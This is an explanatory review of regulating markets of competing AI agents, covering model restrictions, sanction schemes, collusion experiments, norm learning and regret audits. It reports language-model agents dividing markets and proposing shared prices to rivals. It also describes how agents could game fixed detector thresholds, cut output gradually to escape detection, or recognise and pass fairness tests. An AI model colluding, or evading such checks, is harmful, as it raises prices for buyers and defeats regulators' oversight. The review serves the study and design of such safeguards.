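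The restriction limits both sides to Google's Gemini models, as a platform that also supplies the models might do. It works only if the platform leaves out Gemini 1.5 Flash. With that model available, there is another equilibrium in which both sides use it and the total is lower than with no restriction. Madmon and Tennenholtz describe the model as outdated and suggest an unpaid promise as an alternative to excluding it. Either way, the platform must know how every pair of models performs before it can tell which model would create a worse equilibrium.

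In the voucher scheme, the platform recommends a pair of models drawn at random from a list of five pairs, two of which make up 91 per cent of recommendations. If both firms follow the recommendation, the platform gives out vouchers, such as discounts on computing. The 30 per cent increase leaves out the vouchers, which cost 0.0073 on average. This can be justified because the firms receive what the platform pays, so the vouchers cancel out in a total that includes everyone. A platform deciding whether to spend its own money would look instead at the 20 per cent increase, which counts their cost.

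Even 20 per cent overstates the effect, because GLEE reports these payoffs relative to the mean outcome, so a total of 0.073 means 0.073 above the mean. If the average pair kept 0.80 of the money between them, the restriction would raise the total from 0.873 to 0.882, about 1 per cent, and the vouchers would raise it to 0.895, about 2.5 per cent.

Some of the gain from the restriction may be luck. Each pair of models played about 200 bargaining games, and the result of a single game typically differs from Shapira and colleagues' prediction by about 0.13, so the average for one pair has a standard error of roughly 0.009, which is about the size of the whole gain. Searching the table for the best pairs also tends to pick some that did well by chance, and the test didn't run the chosen pairs again on new games. The test shows how a platform could calculate an intervention, but it is weak evidence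 that this one would help. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and firms now have much stronger ones to choose from.

### Who might lose from intervention

Madmon and Tennenholtz discuss the objection that markets for AI agents may correct themselves as firms adapt, in which case intervention could hold back innovation or make every agent alike. They accept that some markets are better left alone. They say researchers should look for signs that intervention is justified, such as one side having much more information or computing power than the other, and mediators should explain their reasons openly. This is sensible, but it doesn't give platforms a test they could apply today.

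Another objection is that intervention benefits some companies at the expense of others, including some outside the game. Under the ban on the price tool, firm 2 earns less and the tool's maker loses a customer. Madmon and Tennenholtz reply that a mediator can require that nobody ends up worse off, or penalize large individual losses, and that toolmakers can count as players too. In the price-tool example, the payment of 0.05 leaves neither firm worse off, but it does leave the toolmaker worse off.

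The Gemini restriction has a bigger problem of this kind, because it shuts Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and every other developer out of the market, and the calculation includes neither their losses nor the prices Google might charge without competition. Customers could also suffer if firms that use closely related models make the same mistakes, as the lenders with a shared vendor did.

### A model that nobody uses

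The strongest evidence against steering firms' choices comes from a second analysis of the GLEE games, by a team that includes one of the proposal's authors. The team studied what happens to a regulated market when a new model comes out. The regulator can't choose the firms' models, but it sets the rules for bargaining: whether each side knows how fast the money loses value for the other, whether agents can send messages, and whether there is a deadline of 12 rounds. These three choices give eight possible sets of rules. For each set, the regulator works out which models the firms will choose in equilibrium, then picks the set that gives the fairest result.

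The fairness score is 1 − 4(p − ½)², where p is Alice's share of the money in the agreed split. An equal split scores 1, and a split that gives one side everything scores 0.

In the worked example, Alice and Bob can initially choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B or Llama 3.3 70B. With these four models, the fairest rules keep each side's losses from delay private, allow messages and set a 12-round deadline. Gemini 1.5 Pro then becomes available.

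| | Before release | After release, old rules | After release, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's model | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Bob's model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Fairness | 1.000 | 0.976 | 0.990 |
| Alice's payoff | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Bob's payoff | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and the split would become less fair. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that each side knows the other's losses from delay, which gives the highest fairness, 0.990. Both sides change models again under these rules, and neither chooses Gemini 1.5 Pro. Alice ends up with 0.03 more than before the release and Bob with 0.04 less. The researchers call this the Poisoned Apple effect. It occurs when a release makes the regulator change the rules, one side gains while the other loses,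 and nobody uses the new model.

An unused model can affect the outcome, just as an unpaid bonus can, because firms and regulators respond to what would happen if they chose differently. The firms chose free text because of what they would have earned if their formats had clashed, which never happened. Here the regulator can't go back to the old rules because Alice would then use Gemini 1.5 Pro. A firm that understood this might release a model, or lobby for its approval, without intending to use it.

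In this example, the release harms Bob and the regulator's response undoes part of the damage. He would have fallen to 0.40 if the regulator had done nothing, and the new rules bring him back up to 0.46. Alice also gains a little from the change.

To see how often this happens, the researchers took every set of two to 12 models from the 13 and added each missing model in turn. That gives 53,079 releases for each combination of game type and regulator's aim (fairness or efficiency). Many releases helped one side and hurt the other, and up to about three in ten of those were Poisoned Apples, depending on the game and the aim.

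These 53,079 cases all recombine the same 13 models, so they are not independent evidence. They also do not follow the order in which companies released the models. In the worked example, the "new" Gemini 1.5 Pro is older than Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already on the market.

### More power to ban

Restriction, the simplest of Madmon and Tennenholtz's four tools, could be a remedy in the worked example. A regulator that banned Gemini 1.5 Pro could keep the old rules, and the payoffs would return to 0.49 and 0.50.

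Across all the releases, though, letting the regulator ban a few models made the effect more common. With four models and no power to ban, the regulator has eight options. If it can also ban one model or none, it has 40, and after a fifth model arrives it has 48. A release can then change both the rules and the banned model in the regulator's best option, which gives it more ways to move money from one side to the other. The effect becomes less common again when the regulator can ban many models, because it can then ban the new model along with others and return to something like the old market.

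The power to ban never lowers the regulator's score, because the regulator can always choose to ban nothing. The market is at least as fair or efficient as before, but firms face more upheaval each time a new model comes out.

This is compatible with the gains Madmon and Tennenholtz report. They keep the list of models fixed and compare a market with and without intervention. The Poisoned Apple analysis keeps the regulator's method fixed and compares a market before and after a release. A restriction can raise the total when a platform introduces it and still be the wrong restriction after a new model is released. The single excluded Gemini model shows how sensitive the result is to which models are on the list.

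The size of the effect in real markets is uncertain. The analysis covers two-player games, and the firms always reach an equilibrium. The regulator faces no penalty for changing the rules and does so even when fairness would otherwise fall only from 1.000 to 0.976. A real regulator would probably tolerate such a small drop and leave the rules alone. Chance could also affect the results more than in Madmon and Tennenholtz's test, because splitting the bargaining games by rules as well as by models leaves only about 25 games for each combination. The standard error of an average payoff is then roughly 0.03, about the same as the shifts in the worked example, so some of the rule changes may be responses to noise.

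The regulator also knows how every pair of models would perform under every set of rules, including rules the market has never used. A real regulator would have to learn this by testing. Adding a fourteenth model to the 13 would create 27 new pairings to test under each of the eight sets of rules, or 216 combinations in all.

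## Writing the rules, the evidence and the sanctions

An enforcer can let firms choose their own models and regulate how the agents behave. It then has less need to predict how each new model will perform, but it must write rules that firms can read in advance and software can apply. A complete rule specifies whom it binds, what it requires, what counts as evidence of a violation, what sanction follows, and how the violator regains good standing.

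### A grammar for rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write their rules in a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed in 1995 and others later extended to six parts. Here is a rule for the two sellers, which reads as one sentence down the right-hand column.

| Part | What it covers | Rule for the sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whom the rule binds | Any agent that sells on the marketplace |
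| Deontic | Whether the act is required, allowed or forbidden | must not |
| Aim | The act | make a false statement |
| Object | What the act concerns | about a product it offers |
| Condition | When the rule applies | in a listing or a message to a buyer, |
| Or else | The penalty | or else its owner pays a fine of 8. |

Without the last part, this would be only a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's narrower sense. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) use this distinction in a companion theory paper, also called *Institutional AI*, to explain why instructions in a prompt are fragile. An agent follows them if its training inclines it to, and may drop them when they get in the way of its goal. A penalty gives the agent a reason to comply even if its training doesn't incline it to.

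The grammar has no separate part for evidence, and the team's experiment on collusion puts it in the condition. One core rule obliges each firm to choose its quantities independently, and its condition is that a detector finds signs of collusion in public market data. This is convenient for software, but it treats signs of collusion as collusion itself. The rule therefore penalizes innocent firms that trigger the detector and misses firms that collude without triggering it.

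The seller rule keeps the two apart, so it needs another clause. For example, a statement could count as false if a tester buys the product and finds that it lacks a feature the agent described. This clause would determine much of what the rule covers in practice. In the watch-case example, a tester could check whether the case was silicone, but the claim of "high-quality materials" would pass. If rivals supplied the evidence instead, the rule would also need penalties for false reports.

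An agent needs repeated testing because it writes new claims every day. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws a similar contrast with building codes, noting that software can check a building's design once, before construction, but an agent's behaviour needs continuous checks.

### How large the sanction must be

The fine of 8 comes from the seller table, where a seller gains 2 by lying while its rival is honest. If the enforcer catches one lie in four, the fine S must satisfy 0.25 × S ≥ 2, so S must be at least 8. At exactly 8, the seller is indifferent between lying and being honest, so a cautious enforcer would set the fine a little higher.

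Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a similar condition for deterring collusion:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit a firm earns per round when the firms collude rather than compete. S is a firm's expected loss from fines and suspension if the enforcer acts, and p is the probability that the enforcer acts on the evidence within a monitoring window.

The published condition is inconsistent because p, the probability of detection, covers a whole window, while Δπ, the gain from lying, covers one round. Suppose the window is ten rounds long and a seller gains 2 by lying in each round, or 20 in total. If the enforcer has a 25 per cent chance of catching it at some point in the window, the sanction has to be at least 80. The published condition would allow a sanction of 8, which costs the seller 2 on average and leaves it 18 better off. A sanction of 8 is enough only if the enforcer has a 25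 per cent chance of catching each lie and fines every one it catches, because it would then catch 2.5 lies on average over the ten rounds and collect 20. A specification should therefore state what period the detection rate covers and whether repeated violations bring separate fines.

The right way to measure Δπ also depends on the violation. Comparing two firms that break the rule with two that keep it makes sense for collusion, which takes at least two firms. It would give the wrong answer for lying. Two lying sellers earn 1 each and two honest ones earn 3 each, so Δπ would be −2 and no sanction would seem necessary. The companion paper uses a better measure for lies, the gain to a firm that breaks the rule alone. But its proof leaves out p, which amounts to assuming that the enforcer catches every violation.

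### Warnings and ways back

A governance graph fills in the rest of the specification. It is a public, machine-readable list of the states an agent can be in and the evidence that moves it from one to another. Pierucci and colleagues write the moves as a function δ that takes the agent's current state and a signal about its behaviour and gives its next state. For the sellers, part of the list might be:

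- δ(clear, false claim) = warned
- δ(warned, false claim) = fined
- δ(warned, five rounds with no false claim) = clear

Each state can also limit what the agent may do, and each move can have a waiting period before it applies to the same agent again. A public file, the manifest, contains the list, the rules and the size of the fines. An auditor can inspect the manifest without seeing any firm's model, and it works for agents of any design.

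The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended, and about three settings to choose: what triggers a suspension, how long it lasts and what the agent can't do during it. It penalizes a small slip the same way as deliberate fraud. Adding a warning state brings the number of settings to about nine, which makes the graph harder to calibrate and gives agents more places to look for loopholes.

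A warning mainly protects honest sellers from the enforcer's mistakes. Suppose the enforcer wrongly flags an honest seller in 2 per cent of rounds, and fines only sellers that are flagged again within five rounds of a warning. An honest seller that has been warned then has about a 10 per cent chance of a fine, while one that goes on lying has about a 76 per cent chance. The figure for honest sellers assumes that mistakes are independent, but an unusual product that confuses the enforcer once will probably confuse it again.

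The weakness is that a warning carries no fine. A seller can lie until it gets a warning, behave for five rounds until the warning expires, and start again. If one lie in four is caught, the seller lies for four rounds on average, gains 8 each time and never pays a fine. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention such "zero-cost cycles" among the loopholes that designers should test for. The enforcer could make warnings permanent, but then an honest seller would eventually be fined because of a mistake.

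### The experiment on dividing a market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph on language-model agents that had a chance to collude. The agents ran two firms that sold the same two products, A and B, and chose only how much of each to make, a setup known as Cournot competition. The price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms made. One firm could make A for $40 a unit and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. The agents could not talk to each other, but they saw past prices, quantities and profits and kept notes from round to round. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit.

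Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each making one product and leaving the other to its rival. The researchers measured this by specialisation, which is how unevenly a firm splits its output between the products, and by concentration, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares for a product. Concentration is 0.5 if the two firms share the market equally and 1 if one firm has all of it. The researchers compared both measures with their values in the Nash equilibrium and graded each run from mild to severe.

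Three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) each played against themselves and each other, for six pairings in total. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three conditions, or 90 runs per condition. The first condition had no rules. In the second, the prompt prohibited collusion, dividing the market and holding back output, and warned that the firm's decisions might be monitored. The third omitted this prohibition but enforced a governance graph.

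The detector was ordinary software with fixed thresholds and no language model. It checked for firms changing output in the same direction at once, firms' quantities staying unusually close together, high concentration and high specialisation. The researchers set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, which meant missing some early cases. A separate program, the controller, then moved the firm to another state if the manifest allowed it, and recorded the evidence in a log that nobody could alter.

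A firm's first offence brought a warning. Further offences brought fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent offenders could also be suspended, and they earned nothing while suspended. A firm with two clean rounds in a row received a credit that lowered the fine by one level. Every round, both firms received a notice with their own status, their rival's status and advice on how to recover.

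| Collusion grade | No rules | Prohibition in prompt | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| Moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The prohibition helped when Grok-4 Fast played itself, but two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with the prohibition than without it.

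### What the fines changed

The sanctions corrected agents more than they deterred them. The threat of fines was not enough on its own, as the controller took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines a run, and suspended firms 12 times. In the runs with enforcement, the first sanction typically took effect around the fifth round. Correction at that point still helps if a market lasts for many rounds, but it would do little about a seller that makes one dishonest sale and leaves.

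The fines also may not have caused all of the improvement. The notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and the number of clean rounds firms still needed, while the prohibition in the prompt never changed. No condition gave agents the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of regular, specific advice.

Another problem is that the researchers judged success by the same market statistics that triggered the fines. In the Nash equilibrium, concentration is about 0.54. Firms could get relief from penalties only if concentration was at or below 0.65, and it had to reach about 0.97 to earn a severe grade on its own. Firms that did what the controller wanted were therefore almost certain to get better grades, whether or not buyers were better off.

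Firms could run a cartel that these grades would miss. In equilibrium, the two firms together make about 73 units of each product, at a price of $63. Suppose both cut their output of both products by the same proportion, to a combined 56 units of each product. The price rises to $72 and each firm's profit rises by 10 per cent. But market shares and specialisation stay the same, so the run would be graded as having no evidence of collusion. The detector might flag a sudden cut in output by both firms, but they could avoid this by cutting gradually. Auditing the agents might catch such a scheme.

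The profits also raise doubts about how much the firms colluded without rules. The two firms together earned an average of $79,829 a run. At the Nash equilibrium they would earn about $2,889 a round, so their average equals 27.6 rounds of competitive profits. At least one run reached round 25. If all runs lasted at least 25 rounds, average profits were at most 11 per cent above the competitive level, and if they all lasted 28 or more, profits were below it. Dividing the market completely and charging the monopoly price would have raised profits by 25 per cent. Many firms seem to have specialised, which partly makes sense because each could make one product more cheaply, but produced too much to profit from it.

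The experiment is good evidence that fines and notices can change what language-model agents do when a prohibition alone doesn't, but much weaker evidence that they protect buyers. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and suggest tests with more firms and with firms that can talk to each other.

### Norms that resist being written down

*Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Gillian Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that a list of rules can never cover everything an agent might do. In its example, an agent chooses suppliers for a large retailer. One supplier, which has been late with recent orders, offers to make a false report to a regulator about the retailer's competitor in return for a new contract. A local official urges the retailer to drop another supplier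 that opposed the official's re-election. The retailer's instructions cover price, quality and reliability, but nobody thought to include either of these situations.

People handle such gaps by drawing on law and custom and noticing what others object to. Hadfield calls this ability normative competence. An AI system with this ability would detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust what it does next. The essay measures competence by how close an agent's results are to those it would get if it already knew the community's norms and how people enforced them.

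A competent agent may still break norms. If the fine for lying is 8, a competent seller with an honest rival lies to buyers whenever the chance of getting caught is below 25 per cent. The essay therefore uses a separate term, normative compliance, for keeping to norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished. It measures compliance by how many more punishable acts an agent commits than it would by following the community's established pattern of behaviour.

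*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests competence using 50 arbitrary norms, so that models can't rely on customs learned in training. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café, with six to ten agents in all. While doing its own task, such as ordering and then leaving, it must work out a hidden norm, perhaps about which door to use or how to queue. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross for one step. After 200 steps, the newcomer does new tasks using what it believes the norm to be.

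Claude Opus 5 completed its task without violating a norm 55.3 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 44.0 per cent of the time. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so most of its failures came from not knowing the norm. The human score was 88 per cent, counting only the best human performance on each of 25 norms.

The models learned mostly from their own violations, less from seeing others get a red cross, and almost nothing from seeing others behave correctly. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 moves break this supposed rule without any penalty, but dropped the rule only after getting a red cross itself. This is a problem for an enforcer that hopes to deter many agents by punishing a few. If every new seller has to be caught before it learns, and the enforcer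 catches one lie in four, each seller will have told four lies on average by the time it is first caught.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) found that models also learn things they shouldn't. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, tried to discuss exam questions with two better-informed agents, which replied "No response" unless its messages followed a hidden rule, such as including a particular symbol. The newcomer couldn't learn the rule from a record of the last ten discussions, and replacing it with a stronger model made little difference. The newcomer did much better when a second model studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match.

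But the editing models also copied habits that nobody enforced, and the models that followed the rule best tended to copy the most. The researchers then limited messages to 200 words and gave the other agents wasteful habits, such as writing a sonnet before answering. The editing models kept copying these habits, so the newcomer's accuracy and rule-following fell steeply. In a market, an agent that learned from successful sellers might pick up their exaggerations along with their refund policies.

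### Silly rules

Some researchers think arbitrary rules help a group to enforce the important ones. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simple agents that began with no knowledge and learned by trial and error. The agents earned 4 points for each berry they ate. One kind of berry was poisonous and reduced an agent's later earnings to 1 point per berry, but only after 100 steps, which made the cause hard to learn.

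The agents could also zap each other. The attacker lost 20 points and the target lost 35. In some groups the poisonous berry was taboo. Any agent that ate it changed colour in the other agents' view, and an attacker that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In other groups a harmless berry was taboo as well, and the researchers called this second taboo a silly rule.

Agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo, and groups with a taboo eventually collected more reward, even after subtracting the reward lost to zapping. Groups with the silly rule did even better for a while. They saw more violations early on, which gave them more practice at punishing, a skill that works for any rule. Effective punishment then taught agents to avoid the poison sooner. The advantage was statistically clear in only two of ten stages of training, both near the middle.

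Köster and colleagues point out that they supplied both the taboos and a large reward for punishing. The experiment therefore doesn't explain why agents would start enforcing rules on their own. It also has limited relevance to agents that run on language models, which already understand what a fine is and don't need to practise directing one at the right agent.

Another argument for silly rules comes from an earlier simulation by Hadfield-Menell and others. If a community enforces its trivial rules, newcomers can infer that it enforces the important ones too. Sellers might likewise infer that a marketplace that always rejects listings with the wrong image size is strict about everything. But software can check image size perfectly and may miss most false claims, so a competent agent would soon learn to tell the two kinds of rule apart.

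### Written rules or learned ones

The NormGym results strongly support writing down every norm that can be written. Stating the norm in one sentence roughly doubled GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate. Written rules are also fairer to firms, which can read them before they act and dispute penalties afterwards. An agent that learns only from sanctions may be fined before it knows that a rule exists.

The prohibition on collusion was also in writing, but it barely reduced severe cases. The models there were different, but so was what agents gave up by obeying. In NormGym, obeying usually meant a longer route or a short wait, whereas a firm in the Cournot market could expect to give up profit. An agent can learn from a written rule what the enforcer wants, but it may still need a sanction to make compliance worthwhile.

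Learned norms have an advantage where a precise rule is easy to evade. A cartel that cuts output without changing market shares would satisfy the controller's thresholds, but anyone who understood the rule's purpose would recognise the cut as collusion. It seems too early, though, to rely on agents to work out such purposes for themselves. In NormGym, the best model failed almost half the time, even though the norms never changed and every violation brought an immediate, public sanction, which made the task easier than it would be in most real markets.

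The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes a compromise in which citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would maintain a general written standard, publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, and answer agents' questions about new cases. A seller's agent could ask whether "high-quality materials" was an acceptable description before using it. Since models learn so little from watching others, the examples should state the reason for each decision.

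No jury could answer every question from millions of agents, so the proposal allows software to predict what a jury would decide, with regular checks against real juries. Because some predictions will be wrong, the rules would also have to specify whether an enforcer can fine a seller for a claim that the software approved.

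## What a regulator can observe and test

A regulator needs evidence of a violation before it can impose a fine. For competing agents, that evidence can come from market outcomes, an agent's record of its own decisions, its messages, its behaviour in pre-deployment tests, or its code and model weights.

Suppose two sellers' agents raise the price of the same charger from $7 to $10 in the same week. The firms say that their common supplier now charges them $8 per charger instead of $4. The regulator suspects that the supplier still charges $4 and that the agents are colluding.

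### Prices, shares and offers

Anyone can record the prices on a shop's website, and a marketplace also knows how much each seller sells. The regulator can find out when prices rose, and by how much, without the firms' help. But both explanations predict that each agent will charge $10, so these figures can't show which is correct.

Comparing prices helps a little. If shops elsewhere with the same supplier still charge $7, the firms' explanation becomes less likely. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially after both firms in a two-firm market switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. A regulator can use a pattern like that to decide which markets to investigate, but not to determine whether a particular pair of agents colluded. For loans, the regulator needs every lender's offers,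 because fairness across the market depends on how their refusals overlap.

### Whether another price would have earned more

Each firm holds its own agent's record of prices and sales, and Hartline and colleagues propose an audit of that record. A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals charge. A colluding seller keeps its price up although it could earn more by undercutting. The profit it gives up is its regret:

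R = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)], where uₜ(p) = (p − c) · xₜ(p)

Here T is the number of rounds, pₜ is the price the seller charged in round t, c is its cost per unit and xₜ(p) is how much it would have sold at price p. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example by charging $9 whenever the seller charged $10. Regret is the average gain from the best such rule, and a seller passes if its regret is close to zero.

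Suppose 100 people a day buy a charger and the two agents each sell 50 at $10. An agent that charged $9 while the other stayed at $10 would have sold 80, and no other price would have earned it more.

| Cost per charger | Daily profit at $10 | Daily profit at $9 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $300 | $400 | $100 |
| $8 | $100 | $80 | $0 |

If a charger still costs $4, each agent gives up $100 a day by not undercutting, and both fail the test. If the cost has risen to $8, $10 is the best price and both pass. The regulator only needs to know whether the cost is above about $7.33, because $10 is the better price whenever it is.

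The calculation holds the rival's price fixed, so a seller can't defend a high price by saying the rival would have retaliated against a cut. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) attributes high prices among pricing algorithms to learned tit-for-tat or to statistical mistakes. In both cases, the seller forgoes profit it could have made in that round.

This measure is called calibrated regret because it checks each price separately. A weaker measure compares the seller's profit only with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could exploit the weaker measure. The seller can recognise buyers who won't pay much, so it charges them 0.30 and charges everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price would earn more, but the seller would earn more by charging 0.60 whenever it now charges 0.66, and calibrated regret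 detects this.

To estimate how many chargers would have sold at $9, the regulator relies on the agent to vary its price at random. The seller logs the probability of each price, the price it charged and the number of chargers it sold. Suppose the agent charges $9 on a random tenth of days and sells 80 chargers on each of them. The auditor divides 80 by 0.1, counts 800 for each of those days and zero for every other day, and gets the correct average of 80 a day.

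The audit doesn't need rivals' data, because a rival's price affects the result only through the seller's own sales, which are in the log. It doesn't need source code either, because it evaluates the prices an agent chose, not how the agent chose them. A seller can pass the audit no matter what its rivals do, because algorithms already exist whose calibrated regret shrinks towards zero against any opponent.

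### Sellers that pass with high prices

The regulator still has to find out what a charger costs. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated two sellers that used Q-learning for a million rounds, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers usually ended up charging 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a regret limit of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its cost, but pass if the regulator thought 0.3 was plausible.

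The audit favors sellers by using whichever plausible cost makes their regret lowest. A regulator therefore has to narrow the range of plausible costs, for instance by checking the supplier's invoices. Hartline and colleagues suggest that vendors of pricing software could also be required to log the costs their customers enter.

The 2025 paper also relaxes the original requirement that an agent have some chance of choosing every price. If an agent never tries a price, the auditor assumes that as many buyers would have bought at that price as at the nearest lower price the agent did try, or that every buyer would have bought if it tried no lower price. An agent that never went below $10 would have a regret of $200 at a cost of $4, because the auditor would assume that all 100 buyers would buy at $9. The seller therefore has to produce any evidence in its favour.

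The amount of evidence is a serious problem. The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret so that a seller can't pass by supplying too few records. For the audit to be reliable, the number of rounds must be at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (kp̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price, r is the regret the regulator tolerates, π is the lowest probability the agent gives to any price it uses, and α is the accepted chance of error. With ten prices, a tolerance of 1 per cent of the highest price, a π of 1 per cent and an α of 5 per cent, this comes to about 170 billion rounds. After a million rounds, the margin alone would be about four times the highest price, so every seller would fail. The Q-learning results above compare the estimates with the limit without adding this margin. Hartline and colleagues accept that the requirement is large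 and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales, but few sellers have anything like that many. The idea seems sound, but the test needs a much tighter margin before a regulator could use it widely.

A seller that passes the test can also profit from high prices if its rival would fail. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a seller with a low-regret algorithm and a rival that draws its prices at random from a fixed distribution. The rival never reacts to the first seller, so it can't threaten that seller, but it can choose a distribution that makes high prices the first seller's best reply. Neither seller then gains by switching to another algorithm, and numerical results suggest that average prices can reach at least 74 per cent of the monopoly price.

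Hartline and colleagues reply that the audit would catch the rival, because the rival could earn more by changing its prices if the first seller's stayed the same. Both sides agree that prices become competitive when both sellers have low calibrated regret. A regulator therefore has to audit every seller in the market. Even this may not be enough in practice. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that audits of one firm's data at a time can miss coordination that is visible only across firms.

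### Messages between agents

Firms hold the messages their agents exchange, and a platform has copies if it carries them. An email proposing that both sellers charge $10, like the one Claude Opus 4.6 sent in the vending-machine simulation, would nearly settle the charger case. It would also matter in court, because US judges generally require evidence of an express agreement. High prices that firms reach merely by watching each other are not in themselves illegal.

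The messages may go through a third party. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that the software let them share confidential information and align their rents.

Finding no messages proves little, since pricing algorithms can reach high prices without sending any. Some lawmakers have therefore tried to restrict indirect exchanges of information too. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove that in some games, a broad class of learning algorithms can't make full use of what they observe without generating information that is valuable to a player. In their view, recent laws in California and New York could therefore exclude algorithms that compete properly. The same objection applies to any rule that requires agents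 to choose prices or quantities independently without defining "independently".

An agent's written reasoning is another possible source of evidence. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) notes that agents can keep far more detailed records than human employees, and that developers can read the steps an agent writes down before making a decision. But he warns that these steps may not reflect how the agent decided. If the charger agent wrote "supplier costs are up, so raise the price", the regulator would still want to check the supplier's invoice to confirm that costs had risen.

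### Economic games before deployment

In a test, the regulator sets the costs itself, so a seller can't blame a high price on its supplier. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, propose testing agents with games that economists have used for decades to study people. Each game corresponds to a legal concern. Repeated pricing games test for collusion, trust games test whether an agent returns money it could keep, and allocation games test whether it applies the same rule to everyone. The developer only has to let an accredited tester use the agent through a controlled interface, and can keep its code and weights private.

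In the trial, GPT-4o was "nice but naïve". Its aversion to being better off than the other player was nearly three times as strong as people's (0.67 against 0.24 on the same scale), and its behavior barely changed when the payoffs did. In a pricing game where two agents were prompted not to undermine profits, it cooperated with its rival and gradually raised its price to the monopoly level, sometimes higher. An agent that is generous to other players can be bad for buyers, who aren't players in the game.

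The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4o to give weight to what would happen if everyone acted as it did. That version resisted stable collusion and moved towards competitive prices when encouraged to explore. This is surprising, because two sellers who each set the price they would want both to charge should choose the high one. A regulator concerned about prices should probably test pricing directly rather than predict it from games about cooperation.

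A certificate would cover one combination of model, prompt, tools and type of work, and the agent would need new tests if any of these changed. That seems wise given how much conduct varied between versions of the same developer's models in the vending simulations.

Firms could try to cheat fairness tests by adding software that recognises well-known games and plays them fairly. Chen and colleagues would vary the payoffs and the story around each game, and look for agents whose fairness never changes with the payoffs. They would treat software that detects tests as the law treats devices used to cheat emissions tests. Hartline and colleagues are more sceptical about testing in advance, because a pricing agent can receive far more combinations of inputs than anyone can try, and real inputs may look quite different from simulated ones. Although a test can catch an agent colluding, passing it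 doesn't show that the agent will never collude.

### Code and weights

An instruction in an ordinary pricing program never to undercut a particular rival would be strong evidence of collusion. In a language-model agent, the closest equivalent is the prompt. The firm usually holds the prompt, and the model's developer holds the weights. Inspecting either has drawbacks. Hartline and colleagues point out that expert review of source code is expensive and can expose trade secrets, and that a neural network's code reveals little about how it will behave.

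*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) includes a hash of the model weights among the details that identify an agent. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the weights do. A regulator could compare hashes to check that a firm is using the model that passed the tests, but it would have to check the prompt and tools separately.

### Making firms bet on their own fairness

Regulators can also leave it to the firm to prove that it complies. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose a scheme in which a provider pays a fee C to enter the market and gets a licence that limits how much it can earn. The licence starts at C, and its value then rises or falls with the evidence, up to a cap. To test whether an agent accepts two groups at similar rates, the regulator looks at pairs of decisions, one from each group, and updates the licence after each pair:

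πₙ = πₙ₋₁ · (1 + λₙ(τ − |Y₀ − Y₁|)), with π₀ = C

Y₀ and Y₁ are the two decisions, each 1 for an acceptance or 0 for a refusal. The limit on the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is τ. The provider chooses its stake, λₙ, before it sees the pair. If τ is 0.6 and the stake is 1, the licence grows by 60 per cent when the decisions match and shrinks by 40 per cent when they differ.

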